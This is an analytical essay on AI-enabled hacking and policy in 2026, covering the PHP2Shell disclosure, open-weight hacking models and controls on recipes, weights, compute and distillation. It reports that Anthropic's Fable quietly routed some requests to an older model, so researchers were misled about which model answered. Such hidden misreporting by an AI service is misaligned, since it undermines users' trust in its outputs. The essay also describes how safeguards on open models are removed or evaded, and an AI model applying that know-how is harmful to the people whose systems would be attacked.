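In October 2026 defenders had to repair much of the web at once. About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP, and in 2024 researchers found bugs in it that nobody fixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the security team Calif used AI this year to help turn these bugs into working attacks, known as PHP2Shell, that could take over a server. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and they spent months arranging for the largest web hosts to get fixes before the public release on 21 October.

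A vulnerability in PHP was hard to keep secret until it was fixed. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team had heard only that something was coming in PHP. That night, the team used a frontier model and a very basic instruction to find the vulnerability. Attempts to exploit it began four days before the fixes came out (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026), so attackers had either found it too or learned the details.

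Scribner's *Black October* (2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took sites offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how many site operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all and how to tell whether the fix had been installed. The Internet Archive used Claude, a closed model, to write fixes for its older PHP versions, and ran models on its own machines to simulate attacks.

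The feared wave of break-ins didn't follow. By 22 October there had been millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported an apparent first success five days later, recorded by sensors set up to attract attackers. Whittaker credits both the coordinated release and luck, since the flaws were difficult to exploit, and warns that many servers remain unpatched. The PHP Foundation is also receiving more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, giving defenders better search tools won't be enough.

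The emergency shows that defenders can protect much of the web when they get advance notice, though some systems stay exposed even then. It doesn't directly test the effect of open weights, because researchers used OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol to find the flaws.

### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Nathan Lambert called the reaction to open models fearmongering, but acknowledged in the newsletter Interconnects that this case was more nuanced than earlier scares. In early October, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that its weights had been public for more than a month, with little public evidence of much change. Lambert concluded that if Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk.

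The PHP emergency and other serious disclosures followed within weeks. On 30 October Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, looked up what people had predicted in April:

- Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to actors who wouldn't use them safely, and that the consequences "could be severe".
- Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if criminals or hostile state hackers got Mythos, "it would be an actual disaster".
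- Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that attackers would gain "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" covering nearly every program in use, and added: "It would be chaos."

Lambert thought the first two were exaggerated and Mowshowitz's wording was more reasonable, since there had been some chaos, though mostly for people who run large digital services. Lambert largely stood by the October argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not collapse.

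Anthropic was right that the capability would spread quickly, since GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview within months. Its warning about severe consequences is harder to judge because it described only a possibility. Lambert expected more attacks without a sudden change in risk, which fits the public record so far. The number of AI-assisted attacks has risen sharply, but no known attack with an open model has caused damage on the scale Wiblin implied. This supports Lambert only weakly, because many of the attackers used cheaper models than GLM-5.3 and espionage can go undetected for months.

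The record also doesn't settle what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months to find and report flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers access to Mythos before that work was done. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are therefore good evidence about releasing a model after defenders have had a head start, but weaker evidence about releasing one without it, which is the hypothetical case Wiblin and Mowshowitz were describing.

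Other commentators disagreed about what October showed. *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* (Häggström, 2026) called those days probably the worst ever for cybersecurity. That may be true of the disruption, but a day earlier officials in three countries had seen no successful PHP break-ins. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) compares current warnings with thirty years of failed predictions of a cyber catastrophe. It also cites a report that AI companies expect a major attack within 6 to 12 months, most likely on services such as banking, power or water. That period runs until October 2027, so it is too early to call the prediction another failure.

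### Does the argument cover recipes?

Hugging Face and Ng's team used open models without training them further. Their experience supports releasing weights, but it isn't evidence that defenders need training recipes.

Recipes could still help defenders, sometimes more than attackers. Few attackers would need the roughly 40,000 successes required to recover the cost of training the Vienna specialist, but a large company whose agent carried out 10,000 successful test attacks a day would recover it in about four days. Withers fears that defenders won't be able to afford to check every system, and cheap specialists would make that easier. A company that makes unusual software can also train an agent on the real source code and fix whatever it finds, while an outsider may have to practise on an imperfect copy.

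Training for defence and training for attack use much of the same material. To reward an agent for repairing a flaw, a checker has to confirm that an input that used to trigger the flaw no longer does. An environment built for repair therefore already contains a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, which someone else could use to train an agent to attack.

Saxe, who wants more open releases, acknowledges that attackers can make open models more useful to themselves through "gain-of-function fine-tuning", or training that adds dangerous skills. The plan to keep hacking agents inside audited networks would achieve little if their developers published enough for outsiders to train equivalent ones. Zhuo and colleagues don't address this conflict, even though Zhuo's earlier projects set out to share methods for training hacking agents.

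Defenders also need recipes less urgently than weights. Hugging Face needed a working model during an investigation and couldn't wait for a provider's approval. A team that plans to train an agent usually has weeks of preparation ahead, so the holders of the hacking environments have time to vet it. Limiting those environments to vetted users would therefore hinder defenders less than limiting weights the same way.

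## Which controls could work, and at what cost?

A government or company that wants to limit dangerous agents can restrict know-how, environments, weights, further training, access to stronger models or computing power. The rules in force in December 2026 mainly affect large companies. Very few of them would apply to a small group that trains a downloaded model in private.

### Know-how

Academic conferences ask authors to consider misuse but rarely stop a publication. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors report on a checklist whether they have safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, requires authors to discuss ethics. It also expects them to share their code and data, so a researcher who wants to withhold a hacking environment must justify it. The Nature journals can take expert advice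 on research that someone could misuse, a practice that grew out of concern about biology.

These rules affect only people who want a conference's or journal's approval. Zhipu, Baidu and Prime Intellect published their recipes as company reports, which no outside reviewer had to approve.

US export rules, enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), don't restrict most know-how and software once the public can obtain it and pass it on freely. Some encryption software is an exception. A company might therefore need a licence to give a sensitive training method privately to a foreign weapons maker, but it would not need one to post the same method on the web.

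A rule from January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

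The US constitution's protection of free speech would make a ban on publishing recipes hard to defend. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government couldn't require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never issued a new one. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court held that the constitution protects source code as speech. But in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. A scientific report would probably get more protection than a ready-to-run hacking environment, and the status of model weights is unsettled.

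Even a lawful ban on publishing reinforcement learning (RL) methods would do too little to justify burdening the whole field, since the same methods train agents to repair software, search the web and hack. It would have little effect on leading states, and American law couldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing. Authors can more easily leave out the parts specific to attacks, such as a reward for evading a particular security product. That would hinder other researchers much less.

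### Environments and data

Hosting platforms can already restrict hacking environments. Hugging Face lets publishers approve each person who wants to download a model or dataset. GitHub allows code that exploits vulnerabilities if it serves research, but may restrict it when someone is using the platform to support an ongoing attack.

Withdrawing a tool after release is much less effective. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* describes CyberStrikeAI as an open-source harness for penetration testing that connects a language model to more than 100 security tools. The security company ThreatBook bought it in September 2026. On 26 November, ThreatBook announced that it had permanently removed the project from GitHub because attackers were using it, and had replaced it with a closed edition available only to verified enterprises. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of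 CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that there were more than 1,300 copies on GitHub by then, and that independent copies remained online. ThreatBook has a commercial reason to replace a free tool with its own product, but the misuse was real. The security company Kaspersky had described a campaign in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI to take over education-sector networks in Africa and Latin America.

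ARTEX, the harness behind many of the autumn attacks, spread quickly after its developer removed it on 8 October. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that 90% of the 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November first appeared after the removal. Fewer than 10 new panels appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal. An English translation went online the same day the developer removed the original.

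The removal clearly didn't keep ARTEX away from people who wanted it, but these figures don't show that it backfired. News of the attacks was drawing attention to ARTEX at the same time, and nobody knows how fast it would have spread if the original had stayed up. The count also includes many researchers and security testers, and it counts a panel twice if its operator moves it to a new address.

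Anyone who wants to restrict a training environment therefore has to do so before its first release. Restriction would mainly hinder groups that can run RL but lack good security tasks, such as a middle-ranking state with little experience of building them. It would not make training impossible for those groups, because they could still make their own tasks from public records of vulnerabilities, as the seven people behind Feyospace did, or obtain a leaked copy.

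If publishers vetted people before giving them access to a hacking environment, students, independent researchers and people in countries where identities are hard to check would be harder to vet than researchers at well-known universities and companies. Vetting would also make it harder for other scientists to reproduce results. It would still hinder less harmless work than restricting general know-how, because a hacking environment has fewer harmless uses than a method for training agents.

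### Weights

When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected partners tested them. It also promised a "trusted access" programme that would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

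OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this approach as permanent and Zhipu's as temporary. Once Zhipu published its model's weights, its trusted-access programme and screening could control only the company's own service.

A delay can still help defenders if they use the time to find and fix flaws, but two weeks is short. CyberGym gave software developers up to 90 days to fix newly discovered flaws, and the PHP Foundation and its partners needed months to prepare the largest web hosts for PHP2Shell. A 90-day delay would be expensive for a company like Zhipu, because its model might be out of date before anyone could download it. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June and announced its successor in August.

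An executive order of 2 June also created a US clearinghouse to coordinate screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary and didn't cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to the same article. So neither of the countries that produce the most capable models seems to require a review of a model's hacking abilities before the developer publishes its weights.

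A better solution would be a safeguard that still works after someone has modified the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method that, during training, simulates attempts to remove a safeguard and teaches the model to resist them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that such safeguards could fail after small changes to the attacker's training settings, which means the defence had worked mainly against the attacks its developers had tested.

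Removing dangerous material before pretraining has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still had little knowledge of the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and their other abilities didn't suffer noticeably. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user put into the prompt.

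Removing dangerous knowledge from training data would be harder for hacking than for biology. A developer can remove most texts about a particular biological virus without making a model worse at writing software, but much of the knowledge needed to find a software flaw is ordinary programming knowledge. An agent can also look up techniques while it works. Moonshot reportedly removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but no one has published a test of how much training would restore the skill.

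*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, lists 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release. Evaluation is difficult because a developer has to anticipate what other people will do to the model. OpenAI ran one such test when it tried to train gpt-oss for hacking, using a few methods on one model.

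Some companies instead offer separate filters. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, is a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. The filter can help a business that hosts an open model stop customers from misusing that model, but an attacker who runs the open model privately can leave the filter out.

### Further training and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules that can apply to someone who modifies another company's model. The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the organisation that develops it and offers it on the European market. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explains that a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses the amount of computing:

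operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original model

The guidelines estimate the computing for a training run as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of processors, L the running time in seconds, H the number of operations a processor can perform per second and U the share of that speed it actually reaches. In one example, the Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 and a utilisation of 50%. One processor-hour is then about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

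The privilege-escalation specialist from Vienna cost $121 to train. At $3 per processor-hour, that is about 40 processor-hours, or 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. To estimate the computing for the original model, the guidelines multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the version with 4 billion parameters took

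6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations

One third of that is 2.9 × 10²³, about 4,000 times as much as the researchers used.

Now suppose a richer group spends $1 million on training GLM-5 to hack. This buys 333,000 processor-hours, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The formula for the original model assumes that every parameter works on every token, but GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters at a time. Using the same 40 billion as a reasonable estimate for GLM-5, pretraining it on 28.5 trillion tokens took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. One third of that is 2.3 × 10²⁴.

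| Modification | Operations used | Threshold | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna specialist, $121 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.02% |
| Invented hacking run on GLM-5, $1 million | 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 26% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 5.7 times the original | 0.33 times the original | 1,700% |

The $1 million run falls well short of the threshold, which would take about $3.8 million to reach. RL often uses processors less efficiently than the Commission's example assumes, which would raise that figure. Cursor's programming agent is far over the threshold if its own training really made up 85% of the total. In that case, the threshold covers an ordinary commercial product but not a specialised hacking agent.

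A team that can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model used has to use a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, which would cost about $56,000 at the same assumed price and speed. For a model with systemic risk, it is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about $5.6 million.

The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning should not give developers the duties of a provider, so that they can build on existing models without excessive regulation. To cover the Vienna specialist, the Commission would have to lower the threshold from a third of the computing used to train the original model to about one twelve-thousandth, which would also cover a great many hobbyists and small businesses.

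The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of how much skill a modification adds. CTF-Dojo improved its models with only 486 trajectories. The guidelines don't count the computing used to train a teacher model, so distillation can add a lot of skill with little counted computing. The Commission could still decide that a small modification had changed a model significantly, because the one-third test is only indicative and the guidelines aren't legally binding.

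Attackers could ignore the Act and train agents without notifying the Commission. The Act also doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It might influence a spyware company that sells openly in Europe, though probably less if its customers are intelligence agencies.

The Act has more influence over the developers of the original models. Offering weights for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market, even if the developer is in China. Providers must assess and reduce the risks of models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one. GLM-5's pretraining appears to have used somewhat fewer, but Zhipu's later training of the model would count too. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities. An open licence doesn't exempt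 a model with systemic risk.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU Council had approved simpler versions of some AI rules, as *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported in June. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models released before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

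A Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could remove an open model from European hosting services and commercial products, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. So far the Commission has concentrated on closed models. In late November it was reported to be questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

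### Access to a stronger teacher

Companies that sell access to closed models can check customers' identities and block attempts to copy the models' skills. In an April memorandum, the White House treated such copying as a national concern, but a memo to government departments doesn't bind customers. For now, the companies do most of the enforcement.

Measures against distillation are best at detecting campaigns of millions of requests. A group that needs a few hundred demonstrations is much harder to tell apart from ordinary customers, and it can also use an open model as its teacher.

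Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how these measures can harm legitimate users. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June, it rerouted requests that looked risky to the older Opus 4.8. The company told users about the switch if the request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, but not if it looked like distillation. A scientist comparing models could therefore have published Opus 4.8's results under Fable's name. Researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the hidden switches visible, as Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts.

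Identity checks similarly burden people who can't easily prove who they are or don't want a company to keep records of their work. But they could spare security teams that register in advance from refusals like those Hugging Face received.

### Computing power

The US rule on renting advanced chips abroad took effect on 19 November 2026 and threatens Moonshot's supply. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get round restrictions on shipping the chips. An exporter needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

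The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the numerical precision of its calculations. An H100 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 750 of them, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. Facilities that share work over a network count as one data centre.

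A large developer like Moonshot needs far more than 750 processors. But the 512 H200s that trained INTELLECT-3 have a combined rating of about 8.1 million units, two thirds of the limit, and running GLM-5.3 on 16 H100s uses only 2% of it. A small Chinese company could rent enough chips for either without triggering the rule, provided the data centre didn't also serve too many other Chinese customers. The rule doesn't restrict criminals based in most other countries.

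The rule could still slow the spread of hacking skill by delaying Moonshot's and Zhipu's next releases, but the delay would affect defenders, businesses and researchers as well as attackers.

Companies can respond by moving their work to chips inside China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached the country, which suggests that earlier controls let many chips through. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the firm also counts $12.58 billion in cloud business that the new rule has delayed or cancelled. Some of that business may still go ahead with licences.

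The rule's full effect isn't known yet. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change the limit or how it adds facilities together.

### Does control concentrate power?

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued in June that restricting access to powerful models gives a few companies and US agencies too much control. Companies decide who gets the best tools and which questions the tools will answer. Governments can use safety rules to punish companies they dislike.

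Its main example is what happened to Fable and Mythos. On 12 June Amazon told White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House then imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic withdrew both because it couldn't easily comply. Some people suspected a political motive because Anthropic and the government had already been in a public dispute over military use of Claude. Fable was available again by July, when Hugging Face tried to use it. But other countries had seen that the United States could cut off an important tool overnight, and the Stimson Center warns that they may turn to Chinese models.

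The Stimson Center also argued that restrictions couldn't last, because an open model with Mythos's abilities would probably appear within a year. GLM-5.3 largely confirmed that forecast within two months. But selected defenders had a head start by then, and the think tank accepts that a temporary restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos.

The objection is strong against a rule that lets officials withdraw a general-purpose model from everyone abroad, because people depend on such models for much of their work. It is weaker against restricting access to a set of hacking environments, which few people need. Any control would be less open to abuse if it had published criteria, an appeal process and an end date.

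Publishing everything doesn't necessarily spread power evenly either. Open model weights help people who can afford to run and adapt them, and today's strongest open models come from a few companies that could stop publishing them.

### Faster patching

The Stimson Center would rather spend money and attention on resilience, which includes fixing software faster and detecting intruders by their behaviour. Its main advantage is that it works regardless of how an attacker's agent got its skill. Suppose users receive a fix d days after it becomes public, and an attacker needs a days to turn the fix into an attack. Users who install it immediately are exposed for

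max(0, d − a) days

If a fix reaches users in 7 days and attackers need 14 days to develop an attack, users are safe. If better agents cut the attackers' time to 2 days, users are exposed for 5 days. Delivering fixes within a day would make them safe again, whether the agent came from a recipe, a download or a stolen model. Epoch AI's researchers therefore recommended faster releases after GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox in less than two days.

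Detecting behaviour has a similar advantage over blocking particular tools. The Hacker News reports that the security company ReversingLabs examined 184 versions of ARTEX from 11 modified copies and found agents replacing blocked addresses within minutes. Lists of known addresses therefore go out of date quickly, but sign-in attempts spaced exactly one second apart can reveal an automated attack whichever copy the attacker is using.

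The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners published guidance on defending against these tools on 1 December. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, notes that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, and that all of them describe familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. Yet the Trump administration had proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027, and the Stimson Center found the June executive order vague about how to improve defences.

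Patching can't protect users from a flaw that only the attacker knows about, the kind spyware companies look for. Hospitals and factories also often test updates before installing them, which takes time. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, The Next Web reports. Faster patching at such organisations would require paying for staff, spare equipment and replacements for software that nobody maintains any more.
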